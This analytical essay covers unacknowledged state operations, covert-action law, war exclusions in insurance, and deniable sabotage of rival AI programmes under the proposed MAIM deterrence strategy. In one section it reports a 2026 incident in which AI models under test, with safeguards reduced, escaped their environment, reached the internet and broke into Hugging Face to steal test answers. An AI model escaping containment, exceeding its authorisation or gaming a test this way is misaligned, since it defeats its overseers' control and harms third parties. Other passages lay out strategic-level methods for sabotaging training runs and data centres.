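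In September 1985, after two months of denials, France admitted that its agents had sunk the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour that July, killing a photographer. Two captured agents still pleaded guilty to manslaughter and received ten-year sentences, but once France had accepted responsibility, it could settle with New Zealand. In 1986 the UN secretary-general ruled that France should apologise and pay New Zealand $7 million, and that the agents should move to a French military base in the Pacific.

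### What unacknowledged operations do to the rules

Much international law is custom, which forms when states behave consistently because they believe the law requires or permits it. Other governments need to see both the behaviour and the legal belief behind it. *Black Holes and Open Secrets*, by the former State Department lawyer Alexandra Perina, examines what happens when they cannot (abstract reproduced in Anderson 2015).

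Just Security's *The costs of covertness (international law edition)* quotes a hypothetical in which a strike in East Africa kills a man with links to terrorists. Some reports blame the United States, others a local group working for a different government, and nobody claims or justifies the strike. Human rights groups call it unlawful. Other states cannot tell whether to object, or whether the attacker has a legal theory that it might one day apply to them. If the attacker believed it was acting lawfully, its silence leaves its critics' account of the law as the only public one.

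Perina also thinks that a covert breach may do less damage to a rule than an open one, because nobody can cite it as a precedent. But unacknowledged conduct can also make people doubt that the rule binds anyone, until the rule falls into disuse. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how visible the breaches are, since a breach that nobody detects doesn't weaken the rule, while years of obvious breaches without any legal explanation do.

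Even an obviously false denial may strengthen the rule a state is accused of breaking. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ said that a state that appeals to an exception to defend its conduct confirms the rule, whether or not the exception applies. Putin's denials over Crimea in March 2014 had a similar effect, since they implied that sending the soldiers would have needed an excuse.

There are several replies to Perina's worry about gaps.

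- Governments can explain their view of the law without admitting a particular operation. Stephen Preston, then the CIA's top lawyer, did so in a 2012 speech at Harvard. Anderson notes that the speech was strong on American law but light on international law, almost certainly on purpose.
- An open secret may count as state practice after all. The International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that practice has to be known to other states, which is a lower standard than official confirmation. What would still be missing is the attacker's legal belief.
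- The gap may not matter to the content of the law. Deeks (2020) contrasts a "realpolitik" view, on which espionage and some covert influence should face few limits, with a formalist view, on which the same rules bind spies and soldiers and contrary practice does not change them. *Pragmatism and Principle* adds that international law is much less neutral about using physical power on another state's territory than about gathering intelligence.

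The second reply is strongest for strikes and explosions that everyone can see. None of them gives a government much reason to speak. Just Security points out that the hard part is reducing the legal and diplomatic pressures that keep governments silent. For example, Yemen's private consent to American drone strikes came with a promise not to disclose it.

### Avoiding the charge of hypocrisy

Michael Poznansky argues in *In the Shadow of International Law* (2020) that the law drives states to act in secret. Once governments had written non-intervention into the UN Charter and regional treaties, a great power that openly broke the rule looked like a hypocrite and found it harder to hold others to it. A state that hides its role can break the rule and still demand that others follow it. Poznansky discusses the "hypocrisy costs" of open intervention in an interview with the Cato Institute.

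His main evidence is that the United States intervened openly when it had a legal argument and covertly when it did not. It concealed its role in Cuba in 1961 and in Chile in the early 1970s. It openly sent troops to the Dominican Republic in 1965, where it obtained the backing of the Organization of American States, and to Grenada in 1983, where neighbouring islands had asked for help. Schmitt and Wall (2014), in *International Law of Unconventional Statecraft*, likewise write that changing norms in the twentieth century led states to hide their support for foreign insurgents. Cormac and Aldrich write that sponsors hesitate to back proxies openly for fear of breaching the rule.

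One objection to Poznansky's explanation is that it cannot account for open secrets, because a state that everyone has identified looks like a hypocrite anyway, and a liar as well. After the first air strikes on Cuba, two days before the Bay of Pigs landing, Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, held up a photograph of a supposed defector's plane without knowing that the CIA had painted the plane. Poznansky's supporters could answer that even a denial nobody believes spares the state from arguing publicly that the rule does not apply. It also lets friendly governments avoid condemning an ally. This is plausible, but the benefit would then be much smaller than that of secrecy.

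Another objection is that the fear of escalation explains the same choices. Invading Cuba risked a confrontation with Moscow in a way that invading Grenada did not. Chile fits Poznansky's account better, because the Soviet Union was unlikely to fight for it, though Nixon also did not want to start another war while the United States was fighting in Vietnam.

The capture of Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 shows that the charge of hypocrisy did little to deter the American president. Even so, his officials described the attack on Caracas as a law-enforcement operation, so they still thought a legal label was worth offering.

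### American law and the unadmitted fact

In the United States, the domestic rules that apply to an operation depend partly on whether the government intends to acknowledge it. An operation that meets the 1991 statute's definition of covert action needs a presidential finding. The finding may not authorise a breach of the Constitution or any American statute, but the provision does not mention international law.

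The exception for traditional military activities is large. According to the committee reports on the 1991 law, it covers operations under a military commander that relate to hostilities that are under way or for which planning has been approved, as long as the American role in the overall operation is apparent or will be acknowledged. Soldiers can therefore carry out an unacknowledged raid without a finding if the war around it is public. *Military Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate* (2012) warns that unacknowledged killings in a country that has not consented may escape the oversight rules altogether. In 2018 Congress widened the exception by declaring that clandestine military operations in cyberspace are traditional military activities, even short of hostilities. The armed forces can sabotage a foreign network without the finding that the CIA would need,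 though the Pentagon has to notify the armed services committees of sensitive operations.

American courts have also had to decide how long the government can refuse to confirm what people already know. In 1974 the CIA used a ship called the *Hughes Glomar Explorer* to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. When the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked for records of its efforts to keep the story out of the press, the agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had any. An appeals court accepted in 1976 that an agency may sometimes answer this way, and lawyers still call such a reply a Glomar response.

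In 2010 the American Civil Liberties Union asked the CIA for records on drone killings. The CIA gave a Glomar response, refusing to confirm or deny that it had any. It said that even confirming the existence of records would reveal whether it had an interest in drone strikes. By then its director, Leon Panetta, had publicly called the strikes in Pakistan very precise and "the only game in town". President Obama and his counterterrorism adviser also later spoke about drone strikes. In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2013), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit held that the response was no longer plausible. Judge Merrick Garland wrote that the CIA had asked judges to endorse "a fiction of deniability that no reasonable person would regard as plausible".

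The ACLU's victory was limited. The court concluded that the CIA must have documents about the drones, but did not say that the agency flew them. The agency then admitted to having records but refused to say how many or to describe them, a "no number, no list" response that the U.S. government (2013) defended in its next brief. In 2015 a district judge let the CIA keep the records secret.

The court based its decision on official statements rather than public knowledge. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had earlier asked the NSA about its reported partnership with Google. EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013) explains that a court accepted the agency's Glomar response despite widespread news coverage. The Supreme Court ruled similarly in *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022). A Guantánamo prisoner wanted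 two former CIA contractors to testify about a secret prison in Poland. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the prison existed, but no American official had confirmed its location. The justices held that the contractors' testimony would amount to confirmation by the CIA and could make foreign services less willing to cooperate. Neil Gorsuch dissented, relying on a 1949 opinion, which Garland had also quoted, that judges should not pretend to be ignorant of what they know as ordinary people.

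### Who pays for an unclaimed attack

In June 2017, the NotPetya malware, hidden in updates to a Ukrainian accounting program, infected about 10,000 computers at the drug company Merck within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in all. Merck claimed over $1.4 billion from its insurers, according to K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023). Its policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. The insurers' consultant concluded that people working for Russia had very likely carried out the attack. The US and British governments had also blamed the Russian military, but Russia denied responsibility.

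In *Merck & Co. v. Ace Am. Ins. Co* (2023), the insurers argued that "hostile" covered any government act that showed ill will. The Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey disagreed, holding that the exclusion required military action and did not cover an attack on a civilian software company, whoever was behind it. Neither Russia's denial nor the American accusation affected Merck's claim. The parties settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear an appeal.

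In July 2026 an English judge, Dame Clare Moulder, also decided an insurance claim without identifying the attacker, but she ruled for the insurers. Nord Stream AG, the pipelines' majority Russian-owned operator, had a policy that excluded damage "directly or indirectly" resulting from war. The experts agreed that Russia, the United States and Ukraine were the only possible state attackers. Wikborg Rein's *Commercial Court upholds war exclusion in Nord Stream pipeline sabotage insurance claim* (2026) sets out how the judge assumed each in turn to be guilty and found every time that the war in Ukraine had contributed to the attack. Ukraine would have wanted to cut Russia's income, Russia to punish Germany for helping Ukraine, and the United States to threaten Russia over the war.

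In the Commercial Court case *Nord Stream AG v Lloyd's Insurance Company S.A* (2026), Nord Stream AG's expert pointed to a report that Ukrainians had planned such an attack as early as 2014. The judge replied that the war seemed to be a cause, since nobody had used the plan until the invasion. The London and New Jersey results differ mostly because of the wording of the policies and the war, which the parties in London agreed was under way.

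Insurers have since made attribution matter more in cyber policies. In 2021 the Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body for insurers, published model clauses that exclude some state-backed cyberattacks. Most versions exclude those that badly disrupt a country's essential services. To decide who was responsible, insurers look mainly at whether the government of the country where the damaged computers are located has blamed another state. If it has not, the insurer may rely on a reasonable inference. A public accusation could therefore be enough by itself to make the accusing government's own companies lose their cover.

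## How an unacknowledged attack on a rival's AI programme would work

Merck and the operator of Nord Stream were companies caught up in conflicts between states, and the likely targets in most countries that build advanced AI are also companies. Since 2025 some strategists have proposed that states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its projects, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the original argument. They expect countries to launch cyberattacks on foreign AI data centres, or even to strike the computing and energy infrastructure that supports them, according to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by the AI policy think tank IAPS. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) distinguishes covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks.

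The protection an attacker gets from staying silent depends on the kind of attack. The table gives rough judgments, based mostly on sabotage in other industries.

| Attack | Who notices first | How soon | Who could identify the attacker | Would people believe a denial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degrading a training run through network access | The developer's engineers | Hours if the run crashes, months or never if the model is only worse | The developer's security staff and intelligence agencies, if they know to look | Yes, since many would doubt there was an attack |
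| Tampering with supplies | Engineers, after the goods are in use | Weeks to years | Intelligence agencies, with the suppliers' help | Often, because the supplier is also a suspect |
| Cutting the power | The operator and everyone else on the line | Seconds | Police and the grid company, sometimes nobody | For a while |
| Physical strike | Everyone nearby | At once | Armed forces with radar, and anyone who can examine the debris | Rarely, if missiles or military drones did it |

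### When sabotage looks like a fault

A training run is the computation that builds an AI model from data. It uses thousands of chips and often lasts months, and ordinary faults constantly interrupt large runs. When Meta trained its biggest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and attributed most of them to hardware. When crashes are this frequent, an engineer has little reason to suspect that a foreign government caused one of them.

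Sabotage is even harder to recognise if the run finishes but the model is disappointing. The company could blame poor data, a bug in the code or a design that worked less well than it had hoped. The makers of Stuxnet similarly counted on Iranian engineers blaming ordinary faults for their centrifuge failures. If the company never suspected sabotage, the attacker would have no accusation to deny. Its silence could conceal the attack itself, whereas in most of the earlier cases silence concealed, at best, who was responsible.

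Hidden sabotage is a poor threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that deterrence needs red lines that rivals can monitor and have communicated to each other. A company that thinks it has a software bug will fix the bug and carry on. Hidden sabotage can delay a rival, but it can deter one only if the attacker hints at its involvement, perhaps in private, as Chinese officials may have done in Geneva. After such a hint, the victim will look for the intruder instead of blaming its own engineers.

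People could also mistake a fault for sabotage. Managers who have wasted a huge sum on a failed training run would rather blame a foreign intelligence service than their own staff, and a government already worried about the rival might believe them. The accused state's denial would prove as little as the denials over Nord Stream did.

This kind of attack may also become harder to carry out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that very large training runs could be relatively easy to sabotage, but that a small amount of further training on an existing model might give rivals too little warning. It also notes that a system of mutual sabotage needs AI projects secure enough to keep their technology from criminals and terrorists, yet open enough for other states to see their progress and disrupt it. *Against racing to AGI* adds that better, AI-enabled monitoring may make covert sabotage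 increasingly infeasible. Attackers would then be left with methods that are harder to deny.

### Supplies, power and explosions

Tampering with supplies, including training data as well as parts, can go unnoticed the longest, because the goods may be in use for months before anything goes wrong. Investigators then start with the supplier. After thousands of pagers exploded in the hands of Hezbollah members in September 2024, reporters first went to the Taiwanese company whose brand was on them, which pointed to a firm in Hungary. Nearly everyone suspected Israel anyway, and Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged the operation two months later. A batch of computer parts that wore out too soon would leave investigators much less evidence. Suspicion can also arise without a failure. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the chip company Nvidia over alleged security risks in a chip it sold in China,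 and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

The victim of a power cut would notice it within seconds but might not learn what caused it. In April 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California, and more than a decade later the police had not charged anyone. Grid failures are also common enough that the attacker could suggest an accident, as long as investigators found no bullet holes or malicious code. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a power cut would mostly just delay their work until the electricity came back.

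An attacker cannot pass off a missile strike as an engineering problem, but can still deny having meant to hit the AI equipment. On 8 October 2026, drones set fire to a site in the Russian city of Sasovo where the technology company Yandex has a data centre on the grounds of a machine-tool plant under British sanctions. Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* did not establish which of the two was the target. Volodymyr Zelenskyy removed the doubt by saying that Ukraine was responding to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres.

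### Attacks on data centres in 2026

The strike on Sasovo was one of several on data centres in 2026, all of them during open wars.

| Date | Target | Who claimed it | Connection to other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, one in Bahrain | Iran | Came the day after the US and Israel attacked Iran |
| 11 March | Bank Sepah data centre, Tehran | Unclear, apparently American or Israeli | Iran called for strikes on American and Israeli banks |
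| Early April | Amazon in Bahrain, Oracle in Dubai | Iran | Iran called it a response to the killing of Iranians |
| 6 April | Sharif University data centre, Tehran | Iranian state media blamed Israel and the US | Part of a series of strikes on Iranian universities |
| July | Amazon in Bahrain | Iran | Iran called it retaliation for American attacks |
| September–October | Data centres in Kyiv and elsewhere in Ukraine | Russia | Ukraine hit Russian data centres |
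| October | Three Yandex sites and a Sberbank site in Russia | Ukraine, at least for Sasovo | Zelenskyy called it a response in kind |

The March attack was the first confirmed military strike on a very large cloud provider, according to the Uptime Institute (cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*). RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* judged it highly likely that Iran deliberately targeted the data centres in the Emirates. An Iranian news agency then published a list of "legitimate targets" that included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Bank Sepah is the exception in the table because NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* attributes that missile only tentatively. Iran still threatened both countries' banks within days (FDD, 2026).

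Most of the attackers wanted the credit, while the host governments and owners were reluctant to talk. On 2 April Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had struck Oracle in Dubai and Amazon in Bahrain, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). Ata and Hotilin's *Dubai denies reports of an IRGC 'attack' on an Oracle data centre* reports that Dubai's government called the Oracle claim "fake news". A day later the government said that debris from an interception had fallen on the front of Oracle's building. Bahrain would not name the company hit there, according to W.Media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*, and Amazon declined to comment on particular strikes, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*.

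A host country that wants foreign companies to keep building there has good reason to play such attacks down, but it can't do so for long. On 21 July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Amazon's status page couldn't be used to check the claim because the Bahrain sites had been offline since March, according to BTW Media. Satellite images later showed damage at two sites there, but not its severity, according to Shopifreaks' *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

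Two of these cases involved national AI programmes. The Sharif data centre supports Iran's AI platform, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). Israel had said it would attack alleged military infrastructure in Iranian universities, while a Sharif professor told the Associated Press that his was a purely academic institution, according to Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026). Sasovo housed two of the three supercomputers on which Yandex trains its models, according to Babel's *Zelensky on the attack on the data center in Russia*. Six days later, drones hit a Sberbank site. CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) presented this as a blow to Russia's AI plans. Yandex's machines used American chips that Russia would struggle to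 replace, but the long-term effect on its AI is uncertain, according to Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?*

Because these attacks took place in open wars, they are weak evidence of what a state would admit in peacetime, but better evidence of how quickly news of a damaged data centre gets out.

### Companies that cannot keep quiet

Truman could hide the presence of Soviet pilots over Korea because the people who knew about it worked for him. An attack on an American data centre would be harder to hide, because the people who knew about it would work for a company whose customers need to know when their service will come back.

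Amazon first said that "objects" had hit a site in the Emirates and caused "sparks and fire", according to Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War*. By late the next day it was describing drone strikes (Fortune, 2026). Yandex also began by reporting an "incident" and power problems, and told customers to move their work elsewhere. Later the same day it confirmed that drones had hit Sasovo, according to Cyprus Mail's *Drones hit Yandex site in first major attack on Russian data hub* (2026). Even in Russia, where the state controls most of the press, a company could not blame a data centre fire on a power fault for a full day.

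Disclosure rules have a similar effect. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule that requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of concluding that it matters to investors. The attorney general can delay disclosure, at first for up to 30 days, if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety. The company does not have to say who attacked it. The European Union's NIS2 directive requires operators of important infrastructure, including data centres, to warn the authorities within 24 hours, but the warning need not be public. A European government could therefore learn of an attack early and still keep it secret for a time.

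A spoiled training run puts much less pressure on a company to disclose it, because no customer has lost anything. The company may not consider it important enough to disclose, and would rather not show investors that its security is weak. So the attack that is easiest to mistake for a fault is also the one its victim could most easily hide. Governments can also take back control of the decision to disclose by running AI projects themselves. In August 2026, Vladimir Putin gave the Russian state the power to take over critical infrastructure that it considers poorly protected from drones. An AI project on a military base would have no paying customers and no duty to inform investors.

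### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its internal systems and obtained some datasets and credentials. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it had contained the intrusion and informed law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens. Its own AI tools had reconstructed the intruder's actions from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that it said would normally take days, but the company did not know whose agents they were or which model powered them.

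Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model with some of their safeguards reduced. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face later dated the activity to 9–13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026).

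No government ordered the attack, and none could have kept it secret, because Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it within days to protect its users. The disclosure didn't identify the culprit. That became known because OpenAI's security staff had noticed the strange activity internally and the company chose to say so publicly. An intelligence agency that had carried out the attack would have had the same records, but strong reasons to keep them secret.

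### "An agent acted without authority"

A state could try to use this kind of accident as an excuse, conceding that the attack came from its own computers but saying that an AI agent had exceeded its instructions during a test. This is an inference from OpenAI's case, not an argument from the strategy literature. Such an excuse would fall between denial and acknowledgment, since the state would admit the attack but deny that it had decided to carry it out. The State Department briefly made much the same claim about the U-2 flight in May 1960.

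The excuse would probably fail in court, because the rule on spies who exceed their orders would presumably also cover an AI agent they launched. It might work better politically, since the victim need not respond to an accident as it would to a deliberate challenge. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told The Record that his company strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

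Delangue had reasons to believe the story of a test gone wrong, and a state would find it hard to provide similar ones. OpenAI was working with his security team and had asked outside experts, including the research group METR, to assess what the models had done. The agents had also stolen test answers, which fits the story. It would be much harder to believe that a military agent had accidentally entered a rival's training cluster and spoiled the run. A government that claimed this would also be admitting that it cannot control its own cyberweapons, and few people would accept the explanation twice.

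### From a bad result to an accusation

Suppose a foreign intelligence service breaks into a listed American company and quietly degrades a training run. The dates below are invented.

| Day | What happens | Who could end the silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The new model does worse than expected, and engineers check the data and code | Only someone on the attacker's side |
| 20 | A second run also disappoints, and some staff suspect sabotage | An employee who talks to a reporter |
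| 45 | Security staff find an intruder, and the company hires investigators and calls the FBI | The company, the investigators or an official |
| 50 | The company discloses a break-in without naming a suspect | Anyone who can work out who did it |
| 65 | A security firm links the intruder to a foreign intelligence service, whose government denies it | The US government, by endorsing the report |
| 90 | American agencies reach high confidence and brief allies and congressional leaders | An ally, a legislator or an anonymous official |
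| 180 | Washington publicly accuses the other state | The attacker, by admitting it |

The attack stops being secret on day 50, and the attacker's identity becomes an open secret about two weeks later. Washington can still avoid an official accusation for the next four months, as it did for 15 months before endorsing Mandiant's report on the Chinese army. The company could keep the attack secret for longer by deciding that a failed run does not matter to investors, and the attorney general could postpone the disclosure, but by day 90 too many people know for either step to help much.

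Washington would also have to decide what an accusation would commit it to doing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls the lack of a clear American strategy for deterring such attacks a significant gap. It recommends a detailed secret plan for officials and a shorter, deliberately less specific public statement.

If the attacker bombed the building instead, most of the times in the table would shrink to a day. Yandex's cloud service recorded the first disruption at Sasovo at about 1.31 a.m. on 8 October. Independent analysts identified the burning site, and by the end of the day Yandex had confirmed the drone strike and Zelenskyy had claimed it, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026).

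## Whether silence would restrain a state whose AI programme was attacked

In that invented timeline, American agencies learn who spoiled the training run, and Washington says so publicly three months later. Whether a real government would wait that long depends partly on what the attacker had said beforehand. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed MAIM, recommends that states make the threat of sabotage well known, but it also recommends kinds of sabotage that the victim might never notice.

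### What MAIM threatens, and in what order

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, a data company. By superintelligence they mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one state were about to build it alone, they expect its rivals would sabotage the project first, fearing that the state might use the system to dominate them or might lose control of it. If every government foresees this, none has much to gain by racing, and the result would resemble the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War.

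They describe the possible attacks roughly in order of severity.

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Insiders, some of them blackmailed, tamper with the data or the model, or hackers quietly degrade the training so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Hackers visibly disrupt a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant.
4. Armed forces strike data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues think is probably unnecessary.
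5. The conflict widens, or the attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

The attacks stop being covert once cooling or power fails, because the victim can then see that something is wrong, but the attacker still does not have to acknowledge them. A state could black out a data centre, or even bomb one, and refuse to comment.

### Two aims that conflict

Hendrycks and colleagues write that each side's readiness to attack must be "common knowledge", so that nobody misreads an attack and escalates needlessly. They also want states to develop more cyberattacks that look like ordinary faults. Such attacks are easier to hide because training runs are unpredictable, and the attacks can cause "minimal diplomatic fallout".

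It is hard to deter a rival through sabotage while keeping quiet about it. To be deterred, the rival's leaders have to know which projects would bring an attack, and believe that it would come if they went ahead and not if they stopped. Leaders who blame a software bug for the damage learn none of this. But if everyone learns who sabotaged the training run, the victim's leaders come under the pressure to retaliate that silence is supposed to relieve.

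A government could try to escape the conflict by declaring a policy and never discussing particular attacks. It would announce that it will not let a rival build superintelligence alone, then decline to comment when a training run fails. The rival's leaders could infer who was responsible, but its public would have heard only a general threat, with no admission of a specific attack. *AI Security Priorities* recommends a detailed secret plan and a vaguer public statement, which would suit this approach.

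The declaration has a drawback, because it makes the state that issues it a suspect in advance. In Pischedda and Cheon's survey, where Moscow had threatened NATO beforehand, Russia's denial made no measurable difference to support for force. Denials would probably be just as ineffective for a state that had publicly promised to sabotage AI projects.

### The Israeli precedent

Israel has come closest to combining a declared policy with undeclared acts. After it openly bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Menachem Begin's government declared that Israel would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction. Later governments followed this policy, which became known as the Begin Doctrine, but stayed silent about al-Kibar and their sabotage in Iran.

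Israel's approach limited escalation better than it deterred nuclear programmes. Assad did not retaliate, and Iran mostly responded slowly or through its nuclear programme. But Syria had started building a reactor despite Israel's doctrine, and Iran kept enriching uranium. They were the two most obvious targets of the threat and had little doubt about where it came from, but they probably thought Israel could only delay them. Other governments may have been too frightened to start a programme at all, and they would not appear in the record.

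A rival AI programme might draw the same conclusion and protect itself, as Iran did by building inside a mountain. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that this would help, because an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as one above ground and would still be open to hackers and insiders. They have a point, since Iran's mountain site did not have to house thousands of chips that need replacing every few years.

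Israel's own nuclear weapons are better evidence that a threat can work without an admission. No Israeli government has officially confirmed them, but Israel's enemies plan on the assumption that they exist. However, an unacknowledged arsenal stays in place for years, while a hacker's access to a training cluster lasts only until someone finds it. Israel was also threatening states without nuclear weapons, and both the United States and China have them.

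### Doubts about the threat itself

Most critics of MAIM ask whether states could make the threat work, and say less about whether they should admit to an attack. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that states would find it harder to follow each other's progress than the proposers acknowledge. An article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, raises the same problem as a limit of the nuclear analogy. It questions strategists' common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before a rival crosses it.

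A state with poor intelligence about a rival's AI programme might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Silence makes the first mistake harder to correct, because if nobody has said what the attack was for, the victim cannot show that it never had the project the attacker suspected.

In *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in April 2025, David Abecassis objects that MAIM's red lines are unclear and that nobody can monitor them. He also doubts that sabotage could deny a rival progress, and he thinks the immense stakes would make governments' calculations volatile. He still agrees with the proposal that states will not let a rival build whatever it likes.

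*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, criticises the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, also questioned it in March 2025. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to punish the use of a weapon, which everyone would notice. Under MAIM, they threaten to stop a rival from acquiring one, based on an intelligence estimate and before anyone has been harmed. That makes MAIM more like the Begin Doctrine than the Cold War stalemate.

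MAIM's defenders reply that governments will behave this way whatever anyone proposes. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any project they saw as an imminent danger to their survival, and that the right stabilising measures can make that impulse less dangerous. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks MAIM's proposers invented the danger, but a weaker one to Abecassis, because states may well sabotage each other's projects without persuading anyone to stop racing.

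Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, returned to the danger of losing control in an essay on 22 November 2026. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he called on AI researchers to leave the "default path". He was appealing to developers, whereas MAIM had relied on rival governments.

### Why leaders might let an attack pass

American and Chinese leaders would have strong reasons to avoid a war between nuclear powers over a delayed AI model. A spoiled training run kills nobody, and the developer can start again. If Beijing said nothing, the American president could treat the sabotage as a security failure at a private company and leave it to the FBI, but if Beijing boasted that it had crippled an American company's best model, he would have to tell Congress why he was doing nothing.

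Washington has shown that it can hold back from retaliating, as when it reportedly shelved sanctions over the Salt Typhoon hacks to protect a trade truce with China.

The victim may also have something to hide, as Assad did. A government with a secret military AI project could not complain about an attack without revealing that the project existed and roughly how advanced it was. This would apply more often if governments played a larger role in building AI.

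A state can tolerate delay more easily than destruction, provided it thinks it can catch up, as Iran could after Stuxnet. Silence would probably help most if the attack delays the victim by a few months, few people know about it, and the victim's leaders did not want a confrontation anyway.

### Why they might retaliate anyway

MAIM is meant for a more frightening situation, in which leaders believe that whoever builds superintelligence first may never be overtaken. In the earlier formula, that belief raises D, the value of deterring further attacks, possibly far enough that the victim retaliates whatever the attacker says. Such leaders also depend less on public opinion. Denials seem to work mainly by leaving voters and allies in doubt, but a cabinet that has seen the intelligence and fears for the country's future may retaliate without pressure from either.

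American officials already describe their country's lead in AI as a security matter. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that keeping it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The American lead is also small by some measures. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points on a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. At that gap, the American model wins about 55 per cent of the votes. Officials who believed the race was that close would expect even a short delay to matter, though votes on chat answers are a poor guide to which country is closer to superintelligence.

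The attacked state would also be tempted to retaliate in kind because, if sabotage delayed its programme by six months, it could recover its relative position by delaying the attacker's by six months. A denial would not weaken this motive, which does not depend on reputation or insult. The victim could also keep its own sabotage quiet, so it would not need to publish evidence or persuade allies. Silence could therefore make open retaliation less likely and a long exchange of unacknowledged sabotage more likely.

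Such an exchange would be hard to stop. Since sabotage mostly delays a project, an attacker that wants to prevent superintelligence has to keep attacking, and each denial is less convincing than the one before. The victim also has to guess the attacker's purpose, because a state that wants both sides to slow down would sabotage the same training run as a state that wants to get ahead. If the attacker is still training its own models, the victim will reasonably assume that the attacker wants to get ahead. To correct that assumption, the attacker would have to say what it wants and what it would give up in return, which is hard to do while admitting nothing.

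### When every failure looks like sabotage

A declared threat also changes how officials interpret ordinary failures. Suppose they think that 2 per cent of disappointing training runs result from sabotage, and that investigators then find a foreign intruder on the developer's network. Assume that they would find one in 90 per cent of sabotaged runs and in 20 per cent of the others, because spies are on many such networks anyway. By Bayes' rule, the probability of sabotage becomes

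0.02 × 0.9 ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.2) ≈ 0.08

If the rival has announced a policy of sabotage, the officials might start from 20 per cent instead of 2. Finding the same intruder would then raise their estimate to about 53 per cent. These invented numbers show how a threat can make an innocent government look guilty without any change in the evidence.

Officials under pressure also look for culprits. In November 2026, growing technology outages in the United States led Donald Trump to replace the White House cyber director, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If China had publicly threatened American data centres that autumn, it would have been an obvious suspect whether or not it had interfered with them.

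### Telling the rival and nobody else

An attacker can avoid some of these problems by acknowledging an attack privately. The rival's leaders learn who did it, why, and what would make it stop, while their voters hear nothing. Saudi Arabia did this with its air strikes on Iran in March 2026. A state can also make the threat privately in advance, as the White House did when it warned Moscow over the incendiary parcels.

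For AI, a private message to the rival is probably the best way to combine deterrence with deniability, but it would suit some attacks better than others. After a blackout or an explosion, the rival's leaders already know that someone attacked them, and they learn why from the message. If the attacker has quietly spoiled a training run, the leaders may first learn of the attack from the message, and the attacker would probably lose its access by sending it.

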